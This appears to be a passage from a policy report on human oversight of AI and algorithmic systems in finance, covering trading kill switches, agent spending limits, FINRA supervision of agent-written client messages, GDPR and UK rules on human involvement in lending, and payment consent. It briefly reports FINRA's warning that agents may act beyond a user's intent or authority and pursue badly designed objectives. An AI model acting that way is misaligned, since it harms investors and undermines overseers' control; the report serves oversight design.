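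A firm must test an algorithm in an environment separate from live trading before introducing it. The tests must cover unintended behaviour and whether the firm can switch the algorithm off. A person designated by senior management must then authorise its introduction and any later substantial update. For each material change, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. It must also set limits in advance on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of markets it uses.

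These requirements would have given Knight's update a named approver. But that person could have approved well-tested code without discovering that a technician had missed a server when installing it, so someone also needed to check the installation.

Once the algorithm is running, the firm must check orders before they reach the market and monitor trading in real time. The monitoring system has to produce alerts as close to instantly as technically possible. Risk and compliance staff need enough authority to challenge the people responsible for the algorithm. Each year the firm must assess and validate its trading systems, algorithms and controls and write a report on the results.

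The law requires a kill switch. Under Article 12, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so that it can cancel one program's orders without cancelling the rest. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, calls this function essential in its *Kill functionality* (2017).

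The European Commission's regulation requires compliance staff to have direct access to the kill function, or to be in contact at all times with someone who does, so that someone is available to use it. At Knight, the kill function could have cancelled orders still waiting at the exchanges, but the firm would have kept the shares it had already bought. It would also have had to switch SMARS off to prevent new orders.

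In February, ESMA (2026) published a non-binding briefing for national regulators that includes guidance on AI in trading. The briefing grew out of a review of firms' order checks, which took place after a mistaken Citigroup basket trade set off the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets.

According to ESMA, the rules on algorithmic trading still apply when a person approves an order, if an algorithm has determined its price, quantity, timing or another parameter. Firms that require a trader to authorise orders before they go to the market therefore cannot avoid the automatic controls that way. The regulation exempts some programs from its testing requirements, but only if they do nothing except choose investments and people then carry out the trades by non-automated means.

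Firms must also retest an algorithm after a material change. ESMA's briefing suggests that they consider a retest when they retrain a machine-learning component or alter the logic of a kill switch. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. This is a problem for advance approval, because the person who authorised the original version may never have agreed to anything like the current one.

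A firm that uses a supplier's algorithm remains fully responsible for following the rules. ESMA expects the firm to be able to monitor, suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent. This would matter to a firm whose trading agent runs on another company's AI model.

### From orders to agents' actions

Generative AI, which produces text, code and other content, does not yet seem to do much trading on its own. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found "little evidence at present" of its use for fully autonomous trading in a June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. But firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare instructions for execution.

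The existing limits would still work at the end of such a chain. However an agent reaches its decision, the resulting order has a price, a size and a symbol that identifies the security, and the broker's system can check all three. If the agent misunderstood a news report and chose the wrong share, the limits would restrict how much of it the agent could buy but would not detect the mistake.

A system can check the amounts of payments and refunds in a similar way. If an agent can spend at most *m* dollars on each action and take at most *q* actions an hour, the loss after *T* hours is at most *m* × *q* × *T*. For example, an agent that can make ten payments an hour of up to $500 each could misspend up to $80,000 while its supervisor is away for 16 hours. A total limit of $5,000 would keep the loss to that amount however long the supervisor was away.

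Exchanges publish prices against which a system can judge a stock order, but many of an agent's other actions have no comparable number. For emails to suppliers, a rule can restrict the recipients and count the messages, but it cannot reliably detect whether one of them reveals a secret or promises something the company cannot deliver. The harm from a single action may also have no known limit. One database command can delete a single record or all of them, so limiting an agent to one command a minute would not help much. Knight could sell its unwanted shares and recover most of their value, but a company cannot undo the leak of a file.

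Firms can make agents' actions more like stock orders by giving them narrower tools. An agent with full access to a customer database can do almost anything to it. If the agent can only issue refunds of up to $50 to existing customers, a system can check the amount and recipient of each refund. But narrower tools remove some of the flexibility that made the agent attractive, and there is little point in using an agent for work that a fixed routine could do.

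Under the trading rules, a broker's customer cannot raise its own credit threshold, which suggests that an agent should not be able to change its own limits either. The limits should cover totals as well as single actions, because an agent that cannot make one large payment might try to reach its goal with several small ones.

*Illusion of Control*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, argues that people think and react too slowly to oversee AI-driven markets, and uses Knight as one of its historical cases. It proposes replacing human intervention during trading with automatic circuit breakers that adapt to conditions, constraints placed on models before they are approved, and agents that monitor themselves and escalate only ambiguous cases.

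The Knight case supports part of this argument. People watched the positions grow for 45 minutes, and an automatic limit would have acted within seconds. But their tool had no alerts and no visible limits, so the case is weak evidence of how well people would have done with proper equipment and a clear instruction to disconnect. It also counts against a general move away from human oversight, because no one did a second check of the installation, which would not have required speed.

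Self-monitoring is the least convincing part of the proposal. SMARS had no information showing that the parent orders were complete, so a monitor using the same information might have found nothing ambiguous to escalate. The SEC suggested comparing the orders entering SMARS with the orders leaving it, which would have exposed the fault without relying on SMARS to detect it.

People can also approve the rules that a fast system applies. The FSB describes a large international bank that processes millions of payments a day and uses an agent to look for new patterns of fraud and propose rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses were more than 20 per cent lower in the first half of the 2026 financial year than a year earlier, although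 the comparison does not show how much of the fall was due to the agent. Analysts can take their time over a rule, which they could not do with each payment. They also need to be more careful, because a mistake in one rule can affect every payment it covers.

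## Brokerage firms: supervisors answerable for what agents do

A trading system can check the price and size of an order, but whether a message to a client is misleading can't be reduced to a number. American brokerage regulation therefore relies on people to supervise what a firm's staff write and do, and holds specific people responsible for that supervision. A supervisor must approve some messages before the firm uses them. Firms can review most of the others selectively, often after sending them. When an AI agent writes to thousands of clients in a night, it can be hard to tell whether its messages need approval first.

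### A named supervisor for every broker

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the industry body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, under the SEC's oversight. Its main rule on supervision, *3110. Supervision* (usually called Rule 3110), requires each firm to have a supervisory system and written procedures "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. For each type of business, the firm must designate at least one principal, a registered person with authority to supervise it. Every registered broker must have an assigned supervisor, and the firm must keep a record of who its supervisors were and when.

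The firm has final responsibility, but FINRA can also take action against a supervisor who fails to carry out these duties reasonably. A chief compliance officer has an advisory role and normally faces this liability only if the firm has also given them supervisory duties.

The rule also gives supervisors some independence. Except in very small firms and a few similar cases, they may not supervise their own work, report to the people they supervise or have their pay set by those people. A firm could easily let the broker who profits from an agent's messages check them, which comes close to letting brokers supervise their own work.

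The "reasonably designed" standard applies to the system and does not require it to catch every violation. A firm might not be at fault when a broker evades sensible procedures, but it can break the rule by having poor ones, even before any customer loses money.

### What needs approval beforehand

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, or Rule 2210, divides written messages by audience. Much depends on whether a message reaches more than 25 retail investors, meaning anyone who is not an institutional investor, within 30 days. Together, the two rules require the following:

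| What the principal supervises | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Retail communications, to more than 25 retail investors | Approval before use, with some exceptions |
| Correspondence, to 25 or fewer retail investors | Review according to risk, before or after sending |
| Institutional communications, only to institutional investors | Review under the firm's procedures, before or after sending |
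| Transactions | Review of all of them, but a risk-based system can limit the detailed checks |
| Internal messages | Review of those on subjects that the rules cover |

Retail communications do not need prior approval if they appear on an interactive online forum, or if they neither make a financial recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services. The firm must still supervise them as it supervises correspondence. All communications must be fair and balanced, and none may leave out a material fact if that would make it misleading.

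Firms must file some retail communications with FINRA, and a principal must approve each one before filing. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), its staff reviewed 172,898 communications that firms filed after first use between 2023 and 2025, and found 10 per cent noncompliant. Of another 4,501 that firms filed before first use, 24 per cent were noncompliant. In all, principals had approved roughly 18,000 noncompliant communications.

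Unlike the two Citigroup errors, these figures come with a total, so they give a failure rate, but they don't show how many bad drafts principals corrected or rejected before filing. The filings also come mainly from new firms and from certain products, such as investment funds, and some faults may have been minor. New firms did much worse than the rest, with 69 per cent of their 1,295 first-year filings noncompliant. This suggests that an approver's experience matters, although new firms may also have written worse drafts.

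### Email as the precedent

Brokerage firms had more messages than supervisors could read long before they had AI agents. Rule 3110 requires firms to identify and deal with correspondence on certain subjects, such as complaints, customers' instructions and the handling of funds. Firms decide how much of their other correspondence to review according to risk. Software often searches emails for words such as "guarantee" or picks some at random, and people read the selection. A firm that does not review all correspondence before it is sent must train its staff in its procedures, document the training and check that staff follow them.

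Reviewers must record who they are, which message they reviewed, when they reviewed it and what the firm did about any significant problem. FINRA explicitly prohibits rubber-stamping, stating that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". Supervisors can delegate parts of the review to unregistered people but remain responsible for it. They can also use generative AI in the review if the firm vets, tests and monitors the tool.

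Selective review gives brokers a reason to be careful, because a supervisor may read any email, but it does not deter an agent. It can still catch an agent's faults, because software faults often repeat. A supervisor who reads 40 of an agent's messages will almost certainly find a fault that affects one message in ten, but will probably miss one that affects one in a thousand.

### FINRA's statements on agents

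In December 2025, FINRA (2025) added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report for 2026. It warned that agents may act without human validation and approval, and may go beyond what the user intended or had authority to do. Because agents reason over many steps, their outcomes can also be hard to trace or explain, which complicates audits. Agents might also disclose sensitive data, lack the knowledge that specialised work requires, or pursue a badly designed objective in ways that harm investors.

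FINRA presents most of its suggested controls for agents as questions for firms to consider, such as how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to have a human in the loop, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, FINRA also suggests logging prompts and outputs, tracking which version of a model the firm used and when, and having people check outputs regularly. The report creates no new requirements and does not specify which actions need a person's approval.

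In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Ruppert, concedes that agents may lack the "transparency and predictability that traditional supervisory and governance practices assume". The post describes six types of agent that firms are beginning to explore, which converse with users, write software, detect fraud, monitor trading and possible money laundering, automate business processes, or execute trades. The fraud and monitoring agents do some of the supervisors' own work, so one agent could end up checking another while a person is responsible for both. Neither the post nor the report's section on AI cites an enforcement case about an agent, so firms have little guidance on how FINRA would judge such a case.

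### Three thousand messages overnight

Suppose a brokerage firm has 3,000 retail clients whose bonds mature next month. One evening a broker tells an agent to write to each client about the maturity, using the client's account records. By morning the agent has sent 3,000 personalised messages. Most give only the date and the amount, but some also suggest putting the money into a particular bond fund.

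The applicable rule depends on what counts as one communication. If the messages share the same text and differ only in names, dates and amounts, the firm has in substance sent one retail communication to 3,000 people. If the agent wrote each message from scratch, the firm could argue that it sent 3,000 pieces of correspondence, each to one person. Rule 2210's definitions do not specify how different two messages must be to count as separate communications. Under the second reading, oddly, an agent that writes more freely would need less prior approval. A cautious firm would treat the batch as a retail communication.

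Even then, the purely factual messages would not need approval beforehand. But while the responsible principal was asleep, the agent added a sentence suggesting a fund, and messages with that sentence would need prior approval because they make a recommendation. The firm would also have to file them with FINRA within ten business days of first use, unless an exclusion applied. Carlton Fields' *FINRA Eyes Rules Overhaul for Retail Communications* (2026) points out that the SEC's Regulation Best Interest applies separately when a firm recommends a security to a retail customer. That regulation requires the firm to act in the customer's best interest.

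The principal could have approved each message, a template or a boundary. Approving each message would take 100 hours at two minutes per message. Twenty principals could finish in five hours, but the messages would have to wait for them, and reviewing 150 similar texts each would probably cause approval fatigue.

With a template, the principal carefully reads and approves fixed wording once, with blanks for the name, bond, date and amount, and software blocks any message that departs from it. This fits the present rule well, since clients receive the words that the principal read. FINRA already excuses firms from refiling a retail communication if it is based on a filed template and only statistics or certain factual passages have changed. But ordinary mail-merge software can fill in the blanks without an agent, and a template does not protect against a wrong amount in the account records.

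With a boundary, the agent writes its own text within limits that the principal has approved. For example, it may write only to clients on a list and may not mention products, past performance or forecasts. Software holds back any message outside the limits. This suits the factual messages. For messages that recommend the fund, it is hard to reconcile with the present rule that a principal must approve each retail communication, not just a description of acceptable ones. Software also detects forbidden words more reliably than omissions. A message could describe the fund's higher income in permitted language and still mislead the client by leaving out that the fund can lose value.

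The firm could combine these methods. The agent would write the factual notices within set limits and could insert an approved paragraph about the fund but not alter it. Everything else would need the principal's approval first. The firm would still need to check which clients received the paragraph, because approved wording does not make the fund suitable for all of them. It would also have to identify and handle any instructions in clients' replies, such as an order to sell sent at three in the morning.

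If a client complained later, the firm would need to produce the messages and show how it had supervised them. For each retail communication, Rule 2210 requires the firm to keep a copy, the dates of use, and the name of any principal who approved it, with the date of approval. If no principal approved it before use, the firm must record the name of the person who prepared or distributed it. An agent is not a person, so the firm would presumably name the broker who gave the agent the task.

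Those records alone would not show that the supervision was reasonable. Better evidence would include the written procedures in force that night, the results of tests before launch, the messages that software held back, and reviewers' notes on what they read and corrected. The firm should also have kept a record of the agent's instructions, tools and model version. Without these, nobody could tell whether the tests had covered the system that wrote to the clients.

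This evidence would help show whether the firm and the named supervisor had failed in their supervision, but it would not excuse a false message. If 40 messages promised that the fund could not lose value, the firm made 40 false statements, which Rule 2210 prohibits regardless of who or what wrote them.

### Whether the rules fit

FINRA says its rules are technology-neutral. According to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a conference that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI" and that having accountable people will matter even more as firms adopt agents. There is a good case for this view, because a duty to supervise reasonably can adapt to new tools without a new rule for each, and a firm cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its software.

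Gupta (2026), a data scientist writing in a personal capacity, argues in a comment letter to FINRA, *Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210*, that the "unit of supervision has to move from the message to the model". Gupta calls reviewing any one message "theater" when a model drafts ten thousand, and proposes that firms test the system against Rule 2210's standards before use, monitor its output, send high-risk messages to a person, and have people independent of the business assess the system.

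The letter goes too far about reading single messages, since one message can reveal a fault that thousands share. But Rule 3110 was plainly written for people. It requires firms to assign each registered person a supervisor, make sure supervisors are qualified, and discuss compliance with brokers at least once a year. A trained broker will probably behave much the same from one month to the next, but an agent can behave differently as soon as someone changes its prompt, gives it a new tool or replaces the underlying model. The rule applies to the agent only through the people who use and supervise it, and they may not know anything has changed. Testing the system addresses this problem only if the firm repeats the tests after such changes.

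FINRA accepts part of the criticism. In July 2026 it proposed to end the general requirement for a principal to approve retail communications before use, partly because of the "speed and volume" of AI-generated messages. Each firm would decide which categories need prior approval, using factors such as how complex the product is, whether the message includes a recommendation or performance data, and whether it appears tailored to an individual. In the bond example, it would matter much less whether the firm had sent one communication or 3,000, and personalisation could be a reason for more scrutiny. Research reports for retail investors would still need prior approval, according to Mondaq's *FINRA Seeks To Modernize Rule 2210* (2026).

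FINRA acknowledges that the change may reduce oversight of some communications but expects no material loss of investor protection. Its figures cannot confirm this because they measure how often approved communications failed, but not how often they would have failed without approval. Corso (2026), in *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications*, reports that a coalition of state regulators urged FINRA to monitor firms' use of AI and social media more closely. The comment period closed on 11 September, and the existing approval requirement applies until an amendment takes effect.

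The SEC approved a separate change to Rule 2210 on 15 October. National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns* (2026) explains that firms will be able to send projections of an investment's performance if they have procedures to ensure the projections are relevant to the intended audience's likely finances and objectives. This may make agents harder to supervise, because software can enforce a ban on forecasts fairly easily, but someone has to judge which clients should receive them.

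Examiners may be the first to decide what counts as reasonable supervision of an agent. The SEC published its examination priorities for fiscal year 2027 on 23 October. They include whether firms' use of AI is consistent with their existing supervisory frameworks, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026).

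## Lending decisions and the right to a human decision-maker

Brokerage rules make a supervisor answer to the regulator for what an agent writes to clients. European data protection law also gives rights to the person affected by a decision. If a computer refuses someone's loan application, they can often insist that a human review it. Whether they have this right depends largely on whether a human made the original decision, which is hard to determine when a loan officer has confirmed an agent's conclusion.

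### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), reads this right as a prohibition that applies even if the applicant never objects. A lender may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. In each case the applicant must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The lender must also tell applicants about the automated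 decision and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

A person can therefore take part before a decision, which can bring it outside Article 22 altogether, or step in afterwards as a safeguard when software has decided alone. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), also distinguishes between involvement before and after the decision.

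Article 22 gives lenders an incentive to add an officer to an automated lending process. The lender then no longer needs an exception to the ban on solely automated decisions, and its applicants lose the right to demand a human review later. If a glance from the officer were enough to count as human involvement, applicants would get a nominal review in place of a real one.

### The SCHUFA ruling

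SCHUFA, a German company, sells credit scores, which use the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely someone is to repay. A lender received negative information from SCHUFA about a woman whom the court calls OQ, and refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

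The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to intervene. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. If it was not, OQ would struggle to get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA could explain the score but would say it had decided nothing, and the lender that made the decision generally did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

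The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It interpreted "decision" broadly to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The score significantly affected applicants because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where it was too low.

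The ruling sets no percentage at which a lender starts to draw strongly on a score. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores surely does, and one that treats the score as a minor factor probably does not. The cases in between are harder to judge, because a bank that examines each application properly could still agree with the score often.

Scoring of this kind is now unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU returned the case to that court to decide the point, according to the law firm Michalsons.

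### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) gives their start date as 5 February 2026. A lender may now automate a significant decision without having to qualify for an exception, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records, or relies on one particular legal basis for processing. The lender must tell applicants about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

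These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations specifying that a particular kind of involvement does or does not count as meaningful. Under the same Act, the test for the intelligence services is only whether a human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. The test for lenders is stricter, because a loan officer who has that opportunity but never uses it is not meaningfully involved.

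Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explains the test in more detail (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also understand the system's logic and limits and take account of the data behind the decision. The firm should record how the person was involved.

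The draft applies these criteria to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. This is much stricter than the brokerage rules on correspondence, which let supervisors read a selection. Designing the system does not count as involvement either, since that happens long before anyone applies for a loan. But a person can decide in advance by setting a simple rule. For example, a shop owner who chooses not to accept a type of payment card has made the decision each time the shop's system rejects one.

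The guidance could still change. The consultation closed on 29 May. In its briefing *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expects a final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

The definition matters to many financial firms. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, 75 per cent of British financial firms used AI in 2024. About 55 per cent of their AI applications involved automated decisions, but only 2 per cent of those were fully autonomous. The ICO also says that many organisations describe their systems as decision support, which implies that a person decides. In a separate survey of organisations that use AI, 84 per cent said they checked its output, but that figure does not show how well they checked it or whether the checks would pass the legal test.

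### Article 14 of the AI Act

The test under Article 22 is whether a person took part in the decision. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, described earlier, also cover systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 of the Act requires these systems to equip the person to take part, and a separate article requires the lender to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

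Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law, and requires the provider to design and supply the system so that overseers can remain aware of it. But awareness is a weak remedy, because a warning on the screen does not give the officer more time, and the provider has little influence over how many cases the lender assigns to each officer.

Lenders do not have to comply with the Act's high-risk duties yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and, according to National Law Review, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Credit scoring falls under the earlier date. Until then, Article 22 remains the main European rule on whether a person must take part in a lending decision.

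### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

All these rules assume that a competent person improves the decision. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested part of that assumption on lending and hiring professionals. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes their three-stage experiment.

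The team first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play applicants. To measure how hard they worked, it gave them five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. To measure whether they repaid trust, it lent each of them 100 units of money, worth 4.30 euros, which an investment turned into 300. They could return any amount to the lender, including nothing, and on average they returned 108.

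The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model for each task used the applicant's gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Leaving them out lowered the accuracy of repayment predictions from 91.7 to 84.5 per cent. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

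In the summer of 2023, 705 banking professionals and 706 human resources professionals each made twelve choices between two applicants. The researchers randomly gave 474 participants advice from a fair model, 477 advice from a generic model, and 460 no advice. The bankers earned what one of their chosen borrowers had returned, so they had a reason to choose well.

The advice influenced participants only modestly. Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants were two points apart, participants chose the better-rated one only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whether fair or generic, but those with advice earned no more than those without.

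It still changed whom they chose. Without AI, participants favoured women over similar men. The fair model removed this bias, and the generic model reversed it. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias over nationality. Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had warned those using it that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Awareness of the system's fault therefore did not protect applicants, which is discouraging for Article 14's approach.

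Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The participants overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. Article 14 mentions only automation bias.

The experiment is a limited guide to lending. The researchers did not test their models on a separate set of people, so the advice was probably better than a bank could expect for new customers, which would make ignoring it look worse than it should. Participants also made only twelve choices and were not asked to confirm a refusal that software had prepared. The results show how professionals weigh advice when they have time, but not what they do when they review hundreds of cases a day.

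### When a reviewer makes decisions better

A reviewer helps only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. If the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes but overturns a share *d* of its correct decisions, the share of wrong decisions after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*d*.

This is lower than *e* only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*d*. Suppose 40 of 400 refusals are wrong. An officer who corrects half of the mistakes fixes 20, but increases the total number of errors if he or she also overturns more than 20 of the 360 correct refusals, or 5.6 per cent. If only eight refusals are wrong, the limit falls to four of 392, about 1 per cent. A reviewer therefore has to be more selective as the system improves. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which a lender or an applicant might dispute, since one bad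 loan can cost the lender the profit on many good ones.

An officer who reads one file at a time can also miss unfairness that appears only across many files. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) gives a simple proof. Suppose a system scores applicants by subtracting a multiple of its uncertainty from its best estimate of their creditworthiness, and the lender approves anyone who scores above 600. Two applicants both have an estimate of 620. The system subtracts 10 points from an applicant with a long credit history, who gets the loan with 610. It subtracts 30 from a recent immigrant with a short history, who is refused with 590.

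People with short credit histories get fewer loans than equally reliable people with long ones, even when the lender treats everyone with a credit score of 590 alike. A loan officer who checks only for equal treatment at the same score will find nothing wrong. Someone has to compare approval rates between the two groups to see the gap, which is hard for an officer who reviews one case at a time.

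### Green's objection

Green (2021), a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that laws should stop relying on human oversight as their main safeguard. He reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. All of them rest on the assumption that people can do this effectively, but he thinks the evidence contradicts it. He told the Financial Times that reviewers have many cases and little time (Ford School, 2025).

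He also argues that the requirement itself does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and lets the vendor and the agency avoid blame when the system goes wrong. A bank with an unreliable scoring model could similarly blame the officer who confirms each refusal, even though the officer chose neither the model nor the caseload. The officer's signature might also put the refusals outside Article 22, the rule meant to protect applicants.

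Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. It could adopt the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval. Private banks don't answer to voters, but their regulators could demand the same evidence.

The objection about false reassurance is hard to answer, and the experiment with bankers supports it: people with a discriminatory model made discriminatory choices. But it is too broad to conclude that people cannot oversee algorithms. The Citibank checker who let the Revlon payment through found the error himself the next morning, when he had better information.

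Other conditions probably help too. The fair model in the experiment removed one bias before any reviewer had to notice it, so a lender may gain more by improving the AI's advice than by adding a second officer. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The team's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends both, along with monitoring outcomes, but the experiment did not test these measures.

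Reviewers may also be most useful in unusual cases. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin that studies how people and machines share lending decisions, considers human judgement indispensable when a case is ambiguous. The professionals in the experiment likewise thought they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances. They may be right, but their choices of applicants were little better than chance when measured against the AI's grades. A lender could test their belief by comparing repayment on loans that officers approved against the system's advice with repayment on similar loans that both favoured.

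### What an appeal adds

Green's argument is mainly about reviewers who routinely check an algorithm's output. An appeal differs because the applicant contributes information the system did not have. She may know that a missed payment belongs to someone with the same name, or that her income fell for three months because she was on parental leave. An officer with only the original file might confirm the refusal however carefully they read it.

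To contest a refusal, a customer needs to know the reason for it. In a case about the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet, another credit agency, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post, reports that her credit score was good. Nobody would show her the mistake, so she had little chance of correcting it. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what information the GDPR entitles people in her position to receive.

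Explanation and appeal also have value when the refusal was correct. The applicant learns what she needs to change before applying again, and someone has listened to her and given reasons. These are the justificatory and dignitary roles that Crootof and colleagues describe, and an error rate does not measure them.

Appeals also miss errors, because many people who are wrongly refused will not contest the decision. They don't know they can, assume the computer is right, or apply elsewhere. Those who do appeal may be more confident and better educated. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a system works well.

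### Four hundred refusals in a day

A lender's agent might collect documents, assess applications, approve the good ones and send proposed refusals to a loan officer. If she receives 400 in an eight-hour day and confirms them all, the lender might maintain that she made 400 decisions, even though she had an average of only 72 seconds for each, assuming she took no breaks.

Her title and her click do not settle the matter. Under the ICO's draft, and probably under Article 22 too, the answer depends on facts such as these:

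| Fact | Suggests a human decision | Suggests an automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| What she sees | The application, the documents and the agent's reasons | A name, a score and a button |
| When she acts | Before the refusal goes out | After the applicant has received it |
| Her authority | She can approve the loan herself | She needs permission to disagree with the agent |
| Her training | She knows where the agent tends to go wrong | She knows only how to use the screen |
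| Doubtful cases | She opens the file or asks for a missing document | She confirms them like the rest |
| The record | Her own reasons in each case | A list of times and clicks |

Whether seventy-two seconds defeats the lender's claim depends on the kind of refusals. Suppose 250 applicants were under 18 or wanted more than the maximum loan. On the ICO's reasoning, the people who set those simple rules had already decided these cases, so the officer's click makes no difference. That leaves her 150 real assessments and, if the simple cases take no time, a little over three minutes for each.

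She may not divide her time evenly. If she spends ten minutes on each of 40 difficult files, she has 80 minutes left for the other 110, or about 44 seconds each. The ICO's draft treats each decision separately, so the 40 could count as human decisions and the 110 as automated ones, even though the same person confirmed them all on the same day.

It also matters that she overturned nothing. The ICO has warned for years against reviewers who "routinely" apply a system's recommendation, as Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) recounts. A reviewer might legitimately agree with a good agent all day, so the lender would learn more by planting errors. If she confirmed a refusal based on another applicant's debts, it would be hard to argue that she was assessing anything.

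SCHUFA supports the same conclusion but does not decide the case. The officer draws strongly on the agent's assessment, but the CJEU was partly concerned with a gap in legal protection that arises when one company scores applicants and another decides on their loans. Here one lender runs the agent, employs the officer and holds the information that applicants need. A court could reach the same result more directly by finding that the officer's confirmation was a formality, so the refusal rested solely on automated processing.

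In the EU, the lender would have broken the law unless one of the three exceptions covered the refusals and it had offered the safeguards. It might argue that automation was necessary for the contract, but that would be difficult if it also claimed that a person decided every case. In Britain, the refusals could be lawful even if no person had made them, provided the lender had told applicants how it decided and given them a way to challenge the result. British lenders therefore have less reason to pretend that a person decided.

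The lender might do better to admit that the agent decides and have the officer handle appeals. If 5 per cent of the 400 applicants contested their refusals, she would have 20 cases a day, with 24 minutes and new information from the applicant for each. The lender would still have to look for mistakes in the other 380 cases, for instance by having someone re-examine a random sample. The ICO's objection to spot checks would not rule this out, because the lender would no longer be using them to claim that a person had made every decision.

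## Payments: customer consent when an agent does the buying

The customer, rather than a bank employee, approves an online payment. European law requires the bank to check that the customer is who they claim to be and has agreed to this particular payment. A shopping agent may pay hours or days after the customer agreed, and neither of them may have known the price or the seller at the time of the agreement. Google, Mastercard and other companies are therefore developing digital mandates, which are advance authorisations that state what an agent may buy, how much it may spend and when the authorisation expires.

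### What the customer confirms today

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments that customers initiate. Customers must prove their identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something only they know, such as a password; something only they have, such as a phone; and a physical feature, such as a fingerprint. These must be independent, so that a thief who obtains one does not also obtain the other. Britain kept these requirements when it left the EU.

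Remote payments also need dynamic linking, which means the customer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for that amount and payee. Suppose a customer approves a payment of 372 euros to an airline, and malware on her computer then changes the payee to a criminal. The code no longer matches, so the payment fails. Dynamic linking does not help if a criminal persuades her to pay a fake travel agency, because the code matches what she approved.

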